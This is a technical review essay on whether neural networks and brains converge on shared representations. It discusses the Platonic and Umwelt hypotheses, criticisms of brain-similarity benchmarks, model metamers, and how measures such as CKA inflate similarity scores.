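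Mahner and colleagues compared seven networks with the same architecture and objective, each trained on a different web-scale collection of captioned pictures. Their universality scores varied less than those of seven models picked at random. But all seven collections came from the web, so a shared human Umwelt would also be expected to produce this result. In another group of four networks that differed only in their training pictures, the one trained only on faces had the lowest universality, 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on varied objects. Chen and Bonner's preliminary comparison of a similar group had still found dimensions that all four shared. Narrow training data therefore seems to reduce agreement between networks without eliminating it.

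A better test would use data much further from human life. Networks trained on satellite images or pictures of cells are a start, and Bosch and colleagues also suggest smell and echolocation. Suppose researchers trained several networks on the echoes a bat hears in flight. If the strong form of universality is right, large enough echo networks should arrange objects much as photograph networks do, and any remaining differences should vary from one echo network to the next. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, the two groups should have similar representations only of things that both bats and humans need to track, such as the location of solid obstacles. The echo networks should also share features with one another that the photograph networks lack, and these features should help predict activity in a bat's brain. Good representations would then form several clusters, rather than one, when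 plotted by similarity.

This test would not settle the matter on its own, because Huh and colleagues would also predict some separation between the groups. They expect agreement only as far as two inputs share information, and echoes carry no colour. To tell the two hypotheses apart, researchers would have to compare the networks only on properties that both senses convey, such as shape and distance. Under the Platonic hypothesis, the gap on these properties should close as the networks grow, whereas under the Umwelt hypothesis it could persist if bats and people use shape and distance for different purposes.

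### Two ideas of a world model

The two hypotheses rest on different ideas about what an internal model of the world is for. A metaphysical realist holds that the world has one structure, regardless of who observes it, and that a good model matches it. Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis to "convergent realism", the view that successful scientific theories are converging on the truth. Phillip Isola, the team's senior member, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because they are "both shadows of the same world".

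A pragmatist judges a model by its usefulness. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and what it can do to catch it, but gains nothing from simulating every particle. On this view, language and vision models resemble each other because both must capture the same broad causes and effects to do well.

*On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that have to interact despite having different bodies. They need to agree only enough to resolve the ambiguities that matter to the task. Two robots carrying a table, for example, have to agree on where the table is but not on its colour.

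The philosophical dispute is partly separate from the scientific one. A road map and a geological map of the same valley can both be accurate, so even a realist can accept several clusters of good representations. A single cluster would not refute pragmatism either, since all the systems might need the same things. Bosch and colleagues recommend pragmatism because it fits how neuroscientists already work, and they do not claim to have settled the philosophical question.

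Agreement between models also doesn't establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose an activity pattern occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. The pattern could stand for dogs, with the horse as a mistake, or for both dogs and dimly lit horses. A correlation between the pattern and its causes doesn't show which reading is correct, and neither does finding the same similarity structure in another system. Landau and Keren favour theories in which the content of a representation depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. If they are right, researchers can't say what two networks agree about without considering their tasks, which are one of the constraints that the Umwelt hypothesis emphasises.

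*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that this explanation assumes each sensor preserves everything about an event, whereas an Umwelt by definition leaves things out.

Universalists can reply that constraints overlap because of the structure of the world. Light-sensitive cells evolved several times independently, and echolocation, vision and touch can all detect solid objects, presumably because the world contains them. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be common to all animals. But they think that what looks like universal structure may be common to only a few Umwelts, and that such overlap doesn't require one representation that is best overall. Huh and colleagues suggest that networks may resemble brains because both face similar tasks and data. The two camps therefore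 agree more than they appear to, and much of their disagreement is about how much systems share and how important it is.

### The 2025 debate and the case for comparing models

Whether networks converge matters to neuroscientists who compare them to find out which is most like the brain. In the blog post *When neural network representations converge*, van Bree (2024) accepted that convergence would make it hard to choose between networks, but thought it could itself be informative. Convergence among networks might only reflect their training images, but brains don't learn from those datasets, so dimensions that networks and brains share could reveal what the task requires of any system.

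He suggested that people with competing views should test them together. In August 2025 the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) held a public debate, *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations*. Mick Bonner, Eghbal Hosseini and Brian Cheung defended the "universal representation hypothesis", and Jenelle Feather, Alex Williams and Tal Golan criticised it. The hypothesis is that people share the representations that networks have in common but lack those peculiar to a single network. According to the programme, "model comparison is futile" if the hypothesis is true.

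That conclusion goes too far, because even in Chen and Bonner's data, networks varied considerably in their similarity to the visual cortex, and many dimensions were only moderately universal and moderately brain-like. Comparisons that vary the environment or the task can also be informative, as the experiments on echoes and faces were. Bosch and colleagues propose that researchers map which systems cluster together, and under which constraints, instead of looking for one best model. For example, researchers would ask which networks group with people, which group with mice, and how much the two groups overlap.

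The day after the debate, Cheung, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Alignment (Re^3-Align Collaborative Hackathon)*, had participants work on the question. "Blue Teams" looked for large groups of dissimilar models that aligned, while "Red Teams" looked for differences among models that ought to align. Both could succeed without contradicting each other because each team could choose its models, so finding out which outcome is typical requires a sample chosen in advance.

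### Variation within one brain

Representations may also depend on their purpose within a single visual system. Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues (2025), in *Why all roads don't lead to Rome*, examined how brain areas spread their activity over different directions of variation when people look at natural scenes. In a "scale-free" representation, the variance of the *n*th-largest direction follows a power law:

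$$\lambda_n \propto n^{-\alpha}$$

If *α* is 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first and the hundredth has a hundredth. Such a code emphasises broad distinctions, such as that between indoors and outdoors, but still captures some fine ones. *α* was close to 1 in most areas of the ventral stream, but not in several higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe.

The researchers found a parallel in a network trained without labels. Its representation was scale-free, but stopped being so when they trained the network further to name objects, even as its accuracy improved. They suggest that scale-free representations suit general-purpose vision and that specialised areas lose them.

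This supports the idea that objectives shape representations, but the evidence from the brain is indirect because nobody changed an area's objective. Weak fMRI signals could also explain the poor fit in some temporal areas. The power law describes only how much variance each direction has, so two areas could follow the same law while responding to different things. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found the pattern in everyone tested and in multiple visual regions. The two studies are compatible, because people can share a code within each area even if the areas differ from one another.

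### Measuring overlap in advance

Universalists can argue that existing differences would disappear with enough capacity and data. Bosch and colleagues doubt this, because a bee with a larger brain and more experience would still have a bee's body and needs. They allow that a huge model might contain every Umwelt, but only parts of it would resemble any one animal. The evidence that agreement grows with scale is mixed so far. Using recalibrated scores, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that agreement between video and language models grew with scale only for close neighbours.

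The Umwelt hypothesis can fit almost any result unless researchers measure how far two systems' constraints overlap before they measure how far the systems agree. Its list of constraints includes surroundings, senses, limbs, goals and energy, and constraints that look different may still overlap "on a deeper structural level". Someone can therefore always find a shared constraint to explain why two systems agree, or an unshared one to explain why they don't. Universality has a similar problem if its defenders can blame every disagreement on too little capacity.

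One remedy would be to score each pair of systems *i* and *j* for their overlap *o<sub>c</sub>* on each constraint *c*, such as training data or task, and use the scores to predict their alignment *A*:

$$A_{ij} = w_0 + \sum_c w_c\,o_c(i,j)$$

The weights *w* are needed because some constraints, perhaps the task, probably matter more than others. Researchers could fit the weights on some networks, fix them, and then predict the alignment of new networks with quite different sensory worlds. Chen and Bonner have suggested measuring how much training datasets overlap, which would supply one of the scores. Goals and bodies would be harder to score. If networks with little measured overlap aligned as closely as those with a lot, that would be evidence against the Umwelt hypothesis. Universality would be less plausible if overlap still predicted alignment among the largest and most capable networks,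 even for information they all receive.

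## The view that brain-similarity scores reveal little about how brains work

Universality and the Umwelt hypothesis are both claims about how similar different systems are, so testing either requires a reliable measure of similarity. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, doubt that the usual brain-similarity scores provide one. They argue that a network can predict brain responses well while recognising objects quite differently from the brain, and that networks explain almost none of what psychologists have learned about human vision from experiments.

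Bowers and colleagues direct much of their criticism at Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour. It had over 200 entries at the time, and its creators presented it as a measure of how closely a network resembles the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects. The test pictures differ in many ways at once, including size, position, colour and texture, and each network's score is averaged over all this variation. Bowers and colleagues call this a prediction-based experiment. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property and measure the effect, for example by showing people the same objects as photographs and as line drawings. Brain-Score includes data from one such experiment but averages over its conditions, which hides the effect of each change.

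Averaging matters because a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. A digital clock predicts the time on a mechanical clock perfectly, though the two work in entirely different ways. The critics therefore want severe tests, which a network would very probably fail if it were wrong in some relevant way.

They also point out that scores vary considerably between datasets. Scores on Brain-Score's two V1 benchmarks correlated at only 0.42, and one network scored 0.783 on the first but 0.245 on the second. The IT benchmarks used data from three monkeys. When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam used a more powerful fMRI design in 2021, they found high RSA scores for familiar objects only between early network layers and V1, and none for unfamiliar objects.

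Networks and people can also be equally accurate but make different mistakes. Error consistency measures this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

where *p*<sub>observed</sub> is the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and *p*<sub>chance</sub> is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. For pictures reduced to their edges, the ten networks at the top of Brain-Score had a kappa of 0.17 with people, which at that accuracy would mean agreeing on about 73%. Networks trained on much larger collections did better, but a substantial gap remained.

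### Texture and shape

In photographs, an object's shape and surface texture usually go together, so a network can name the object from either. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used software to put the texture of one object onto the shape of another. When they covered a cat's shape in elephant skin, people called it a cat, but a network trained on photographs called it an elephant with 63.9% confidence and did not have a cat among its top three answers. CORnet-S, which its designers had called the best current model of the ventral stream, also relied mostly on texture. This is a problem for encoding scores because a regression could use a network's texture features to predict neurons that respond to shape, as long as the test pictures don't separate shape from texture.

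Texture bias can be fixed and is not a property of networks in general. Networks rely more on shape if they train on pictures with misleading textures. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) point out that some newer networks, such as a vision model with 22 billion parameters, favour shape about as much as people do.

However, a network can favour shape on this test without processing shape as people do. In 2022, Gaurav Malhotra and colleagues invented objects that differed both in shape and in one other cue, such as the colour of a segment. People relied on shape and could not learn some of the other cues. Networks relied on the other cues, even when they had already learned to prefer shape and the researchers then froze 49 of their 50 layers. Other experiments found that networks respond more to local contours than to overall shape. Networks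 also tend to ignore how parts relate to one another. In an example from the blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), moving a part from above another to below it changes how people classify an object, but not how the network does. Some of these tests used fairly small networks, and the largest recent models may do better.

### Good scores from irrelevant cues

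Shortcuts like these are a problem for the scores mainly if networks that use them can still score well. Marin Dujmović and three colleagues, all of whom also signed the critique, tested whether they can. They took pictures of objects that monkeys had seen in an earlier study and added a small patch of pixels whose position indicated the object's category. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the patches. When the team used RSA to compare the network with recordings from macaque IT, they found that moving the patches raised or lowered the score. With the right positions, the network scored as high as networks trained first on ImageNet and then on the unaltered pictures. The position of the patches made no difference to the score of a network trained without them.

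The trick works because RSA compares only distances. Suppose IT's distances are 1 between cat and dog, 4 between dog and car, and 5 between cat and car. A network that encoded only a patch's distance from the left edge would reproduce these distances exactly if the patches for cat, dog and car were 0, 1 and 5 millimetres from that edge.

Dujmović and colleagues used what they knew about IT to choose the cue's positions, and natural pictures are unlikely to contain a cue arranged that way by accident. But a match in natural pictures needn't be accidental, because animals with similar shapes often have similar textures. The experiment proves that a network can get a high RSA score while recognising objects in a very different way, though it doesn't show how often this happens. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) identifies another way RSA can mislead,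 and *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) warns that similar representations need not mean similar computations.

In work still unpublished in 2023, the same team found that encoding scores can also be misleading. Networks trained to use the patches predicted much more of IT's activity when the pictures contained patches, regardless of where the patches were. One likely reason is that a patch reveals the category. Yamins and colleagues showed in 2014 that category labels alone can't fully explain a good score, but their check doesn't rule out other cues, such as texture.

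### Model metamers

Each of these experiments began with a guess about what a network might be doing wrong. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, devised a test that doesn't need one. In the study of colour, metamers are lights that differ physically but look the same. A model metamer is a picture or sound that differs from a natural one but evokes nearly the same activity in some layer of a network. To make one for a natural input *x*<sub>0</sub>, the researchers started from random noise *x* and changed it step by step to minimise

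$$\frac{\|f_k(x) - f_k(x_0)\|}{\|f_k(x_0)\|}$$

where *f<sub>k</sub>* is the activity of layer *k*. If two inputs evoke the same activity in one layer, all later layers respond to them in the same way, so the network gives both the same name. If people disregarded the same differences as the network, they would recognise the metamer too.

In the first experiment, 22 people sorted metamers from five image networks into 16 categories. Three of the five networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of how well networks predict brain responses. The metamers made from early layers closely resembled the original images, and people recognised them. Accuracy fell almost to chance for the last layers' metamers, many of which looked like noise. The result was the same for five networks trained on larger collections, four trained without labels, and two speech networks. In the speech test,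 20 listeners tried to match each metamer to one of 793 words.

Training on pictures with misleading textures made no difference to how recognisable the metamers were, so this problem is separate from texture bias. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers remained harder than natural pictures. Across 26 image networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it predicted V1, V2, V4 or IT. This may be partly because the brain scores were all fairly similar, but that also means the scores did not reflect a large difference between the networks.

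Other networks usually couldn't recognise these late metamers either, and those they did recognise tended to be the ones people recognised. The mismatch with people therefore seems to come largely from quirks of individual networks. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that visual cortex shares mainly the dimensions that networks have in common.

People might have such quirks too, but nobody can make metamers for a human brain to check. Feather and colleagues don't think this would explain the result, because changes to training and architecture reduced the quirks in networks, so a system can recognise objects without them. They also acknowledge that a network could fail the test even if the brain contains its representations among others, and that a system that merely copied its input would pass. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used another method to search for pictures that a network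 treats as equivalent, and found some that other networks recognised much more easily. Metamers made from noise are therefore only some of the inputs that a network treats as equivalent to a natural one. Still, if people can't recognise these metamers, the network is insensitive to differences that matter to people.

Fitting networks to brain data doesn't remove such disagreements. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) fitted 80 image networks from 15 design families to fMRI responses from V1 and V4 (*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*). They then made pictures that left one family's predicted brain responses almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, the predictions changed by 0.087 on average for that family and by 0.413 for the others. They compared the models only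 with one another. Scanning people while they look at these pictures would show which families are wrong.

### What an activity pattern stands for

Fodor's disjunction problem is a more general version of the same worry. His example of the dimly lit horse involves an error, but Landau and Keren note that even without errors, correlation doesn't settle what a pattern represents. When someone sees a dog, their brain activity correlates with the dog, with the light it reflects and with the image on the retina. Texture bias is a practical example, because with ordinary photographs a pattern could stand for a cat's shape or for its fur. Researchers need something like the cat with elephant skin to separate the two.

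Some theories tie a representation's content to its function. The classical version holds that a state represents what evolution selected it to indicate, which would mean that networks represent nothing. Landau and Keren find the philosopher Nicholas Shea's version more useful because it allows learning to give a state its function, provided that the state reliably helps the system succeed. On this version, a trained network can have representations, but to find out what they are about, researchers must trace how later parts of the network use them, which a similarity score doesn't show.

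Landau and Keren criticize the Platonic hypothesis but accept the looser engineering sense of "representation". Raugel and colleagues use the word this way, to mean only information that a weighted sum can recover. Under that definition, a good encoding score is fair evidence that a network and a brain share some of that information. Landau and Keren's objection applies when someone concludes from the score that both represent the cat's shape.

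### The replies

In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, a commentary published with the critique in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) agree that networks fail to explain many psychological findings that a good model should explain. But they point out that networks can implement any computational mechanism, so the failure of some networks can't refute networks in general. In their view, networks are a language for stating hypotheses, and each network is one hypothesis. They also see no need to choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. Controlled experiments answer specific questions but may miss what makes vision difficult in real scenes. Large sets of natural pictures test models more broadly but may not distinguish between rival mechanisms.

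Bowers and colleagues respond in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (2023) that they never proposed abandoning networks and had listed improving them as the first of four approaches worth pursuing. The language argument also limits what its users can conclude from high scores. If no failure counts against networks in general, a high score supports only the network that achieved it.

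A stronger point for networks is that they accept any picture as input, so researchers can search for pictures on which a network will fail. Feather and colleagues made their metamers this way. Some older psychological models, which describe objects as parts and relations, explain findings that networks don't, but they can't process a photograph. Bowers and colleagues call the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry".

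Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, traces much of this controversy to different ideas of scientific progress. Doerig and colleagues take theirs from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions that its members don't question and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they test and revise. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie anywhere:

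$$(T \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow O, \quad \neg O \quad \therefore \quad \neg T \vee \neg A_1 \vee \dots \vee \neg A_n$$

Here *T* is the theory, the *A*s are auxiliary assumptions, such as a suitable choice of training data, and *O* is the predicted observation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before questioning Newton's laws. Doerig and colleagues similarly treat a network's failures as evidence of what the next network needs. A research programme progresses if it keeps producing new predictions and experiments confirm some of them, and it degenerates if its members keep confirming much the same ideas.

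By this standard, networks have a mixed record. The discovery of texture bias led to training methods that reduce it, and work on adversarial attacks led to networks with more recognisable metamers. But as Bowers and colleagues point out, controlled experiments revealed both weaknesses, which supports their case for such experiments. They add that networks rarely make surprising predictions that later experiments confirm. Food may be an exception, since networks developed specialised units for it when neuroscientists had little evidence of a food area in the brain.

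Neither reply justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. Golan and colleagues argue that networks explain vision mechanistically because they can perform the tasks and predict errors, reaction times and brain responses better than other models. A network could do all of this while relying on different cues from the brain. The critics can accept that scores are above chance and that networks predict brain responses better than anything else. They also acknowledge some successes in controlled experiments. For example, networks trained without labels reproduce people's illusions about how glossy a surface is, while networks trained with labels don't.

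The two sides have moved closer. The critics are building MindSet, a set of controlled psychological tests for networks. Brain-Score's team announced that it would add Baker and Elder's controlled experiment on shape. The team reported that some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data, although all four networks that Bowers and colleagues list from the original study had failed.

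### Consequences for the "evolution in silico" argument

This criticism applies less to the experiments on pitch and echoes, because their main results don't depend on brain scores. The researchers tested networks in the same controlled experiments as human listeners and changed one feature of the training at a time. Josh McDermott took part in both studies and co-authored the metamer study.

However, Bowers and colleagues also question whether evolution optimised vision for recognising objects, or for any single task. Evolution modifies what already exists, under pressures that change over time. The human spine, for example, is prone to injury because it evolved from the horizontal spine of four-legged animals. An indirect route can also reach solutions that direct selection misses. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley evolved virtual robots and found that those selected only for behaving differently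 from the others walked farther than those selected for walking far. A network trained on one objective from the start might therefore miss the brain's solution even if the objective is right. Cao and Yamins could answer with their contravariance principle, which implies that a hard enough task would leave few solutions, whatever the route to them.

If the face-inversion effect comes from practice at telling similar things apart, it should be equally large for any category with equal practice. Researchers find this in networks trained on equal numbers of faces and birds. Bowers and colleagues object that most studies of people find a larger effect for faces, even among experts on another category. Yovel and colleagues suggest that even birdwatchers are more expert at faces than at birds. Bowers and colleagues accept that this would be a good example of networks explaining a psychological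 finding if further experiments support it.

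## How much of the measured similarity comes from the measure

The networks that relied on planted pixel patches had at least learned something about the pictures, but some measures give high scores even to systems that have nothing in common. This happens because the score depends on how many units each system has and how many inputs and layers the researcher tries. This matters for the claim that networks become more alike as they grow, since larger networks usually have more units and layers.

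### Scores for unrelated systems

Suppose that two systems respond to *n* inputs, that each has *d* units, and that every response is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. A good measure should find no similarity between them. In terms of their tables of input-to-input similarities, *K* and *L*, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

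Each entry of *K* is a sum of *d* products. On the diagonal, where an input meets itself, the products are squares, so the entry is about *d*. Everywhere else they are negative as often as positive, so the entry averages 0 and its square averages *d*. With *n* diagonal entries and about *n*² others,

$$\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2 \approx nd^2 + n^2d = nd\,(n+d)$$

and the same holds for *L*. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products cancel on average because the systems are unrelated, but the diagonal still contributes *nd*². Therefore

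$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd\,(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

Subtracting each unit's average, as CKA does, hardly changes this. Two unrelated systems score about 0.5 when they have as many units as inputs, and 0.89 when they have eight times as many. The diagonal of each similarity table inflates these scores. Every input resembles itself in both systems, and when there are many units it resembles almost nothing else, so the two tables look alike. RSA leaves out the diagonal, and its chance level stays near zero.

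The units of a real network are not independent, so its chance level is lower than its width suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all random pairings of one system's inputs with the other's:

$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{D_X D_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the variance of a system's activity along its *i*th principal component, and *D* is its effective dimension. Four components with equal variance give an effective dimension of 4, while variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.6.

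Width also distorts the scores of systems that do have something in common. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić analyse two random systems that share part of their activity. If the true CKA is 0.25, the measured value climbs towards 1 as the systems get wider, unless the number of inputs also grows. The team observed similar inflation when they fed the same inputs to two unrelated random networks.

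Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, 10/1,023 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however many units the systems have.

Searching for the best layers adds to the inflation. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A network with 12 layers and one with 32 give 384 chances to get a high score by luck. If chance scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected maximum of *M* scores satisfies

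$$\mathbb{E}[\max] \le \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$$

so the limit is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean for four pairs of layers and 3.4 for 384. Neighbouring layers tend to be similar, which reduces the effective number of tries, but deeper networks still get more of them.

### The permutation correction

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when nothing links the two sets of inputs. For a vision network and a language model, the procedure is as follows:

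1. Compute the score that the study will report, such as the highest CKA over all pairs of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random caption, using the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Compute the highest score again. A different pair of layers may now produce it.
4. Repeat the shuffling and scoring a few hundred times.
5. Sort the real score together with the shuffled ones, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold *τ*.
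6. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

With 200 shuffles there are 201 scores, and the threshold is the 191st from the bottom. Suppose a pair of narrow networks has a raw CKA of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. Its calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. A pair of wide networks might have a raw score of 0.91 but a threshold of 0.90, which gives (0.91 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90), or 0.10. The wide pair scores lower than the narrow pair after the correction, although its raw score was much higher. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.015 falls only to 0.15.

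The third step is easy to get wrong. In tests on random data, correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result did not remove all of the inflation.

The team applied the correction to the experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, with the same 1,024 captioned pictures, 12 language models and 17 vision networks. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score rose with the language model's capability:

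| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit after the best rotation (Procrustes) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, *k* = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of vision networks, and the rest come from all 204 pairs. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, so vision and language models still appear related after the correction. The correction does weaken the evidence that their overall geometry becomes more alike as the models improve, though some trend remains, with a correlation of 0.45.

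A further test compared close neighbours but required their exact distances to match. Scores were near 1 before correction and near 0 after it. Models therefore seem to agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because systems with the same geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true.

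### What is left of convergence

How local those neighbourhoods are depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and in a collection that small, the nearest match to a picture of a particular car may be a picture of some other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave*, which Alexei Efros co-wrote, repeated the comparison with far more pictures. For *k* = 10, the overlap between one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the fall. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when *k* was kept at 1% of the collection.

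The paper also tested whether better language models match vision more closely. With a million items, this trend disappeared at *k* = 10 and returned when *k* was 1% of the collection. The agreement that survives the permutation correction may therefore be about broad categories.

On the ImageNet photographs, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks when measured with CKA, but only 51–58% with RSA. Three directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA, so a CKA score can be high even when much of the finer order differs. Longer captions again raised the scores, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Each type of model also ordered pictures within a category consistently, but the two types' orders only partly matched. The paper describes the result as overlapping *Umwelten*.

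Shi and colleagues agree that the overlap falls but dispute what follows from it. Keeping *k* at 10 while adding pictures moves the comparison to shorter distances, so small and large collections measure similarity at different scales. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise warns against comparing overlaps across collections of different sizes. How fast the overlap falls is more informative. If overlap changes as a power of the number of items, the exponent is −1 for unrelated systems. Shi and colleagues measured a median exponent of −0.57 for pairs of vision and language models, −0.21 for pairs of vision models, and −0.01 for copies of one language model trained from different random starts. Vision and language models thus share some fine structure, but much less than two models of the same kind.

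They also question whether the permutation correction has removed the trend in overall geometry or hidden it. After each shuffle, the highest CKA tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which need not be the layers that actually match. If chance scores in those layers grow faster with model size than the real score does, the corrected score can fall even though the models have not become less similar. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the BLOOMZ family the correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.02, but in the Pythia family, where the real score grew faster, it only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When the team chose the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the corrected CKA trend kept its original sign in all four families.

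This reopens the question but does not settle it in favour of the Platonic hypothesis. LLaMA-1 supplied only three model sizes, and the trends also depend on how the data are prepared. With extreme activations clipped, as in the original experiment, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with size among the BLOOMZ models at mid depth, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without clipping, both fell, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. A routine change in data preparation can therefore reverse the trend even for neighbour overlap, the measure on which the Aristotelian hypothesis rests.

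*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the word "local". Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways, because neighbour overlap looks at nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all items and uses distances. To separate the two differences, the paper compares minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree joins all the items into one network without loops, using the shortest total length of links. The share of links that two models have in common reflects the whole collection but ignores the links' lengths. After the permutation correction, this share also rose with capability. Scores fell at both scales when a shared link or neighbour counted fully only if its distance matched too, and under a fairly strict setting only about 6% of the original agreement remained. The paper argues that models share relationships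 among items, near and far, but not distances.

The evidence for far relationships, however, is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind, so the new measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. This would also explain why the two measures correlated at 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but the team could not show that they matched better in larger models.

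The shared attributes that Bangachev and colleagues propose would fit this pattern and suggest that some of the effect of width is real. A wider network can give each attribute a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, so the attributes interfere less and the network's similarities reflect them more accurately. Across 30 models, the extracted directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models, while the raw activity patterns were not. Width can produce both real gains and statistical inflation, and a shuffle removes only the similarity that remains when the inputs no longer correspond.

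### Flexible maps and high-dimensional models

In 2024, Ansh Soni and colleagues reported that the choice of measure can also profoundly change which networks appear most brain-like. Encoding scores avoid CKA's problem with chance similarity, because a regression fitted to unrelated activity will fail on images left out of the fitting. But the regression's flexibility can hide differences between a network and a brain.

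*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), for example, compared a series of models with recordings from 141 neurons in *MT*, a motion-processing area of the primate brain. Ridge regression scores barely distinguished the models, but a stricter alignment score separated them clearly. Comparisons between networks have a similar problem. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* that being able to translate one model's activity into another's well does not reliably mean that their individual features correspond.

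There are still good reasons to use linear maps. *Beyond linear regression* (2022) lists the usual ones. Linear maps make it easy to compare sets of features, and their weights are relatively easy to interpret. They also approximate what a later brain area could read out, since a neuron roughly adds up weighted inputs. This last reason supports a claim about what information is available, but not about individual units.

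A regression also has more features to combine when a network's activity varies in many directions. In 2024, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner reported that networks with a higher effective dimension, the same quantity that sets CKA's chance level, tended to predict visual cortex better. The same year, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in a position paper that maximising regression scores may therefore fail to identify good models of the brain. A network with many varied features is more likely to contain those needed to predict a neuron's response, so its rank by encoding score could partly reflect the number and variety of its features.

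Elmoznino and Bonner interpret the pattern differently. The high-dimensional networks in their study were also better at learning new categories, so a capable visual system may need a high-dimensional representation, which would make it more than an advantage in the regression. If so, correcting the scores for dimension would remove part of what makes the networks resemble the brain.

Dimension alone can't explain a good score. In 2023, Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues used a mathematical theory of regression to divide the prediction error into its sources. The error depends on how a network's variance is spread over directions, how well the neurons' responses line up with those directions, and how many images are available for the fit. A neuron that follows one of the network's weak directions takes more images to predict than one that follows a strong direction, because the ridge penalty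 suppresses weak directions. A network with many directions can therefore do badly if the neurons' responses don't line up with its strong ones. The team also found that networks with similarly low errors could have quite different geometries, so a single score doesn't show why a network predicts well.

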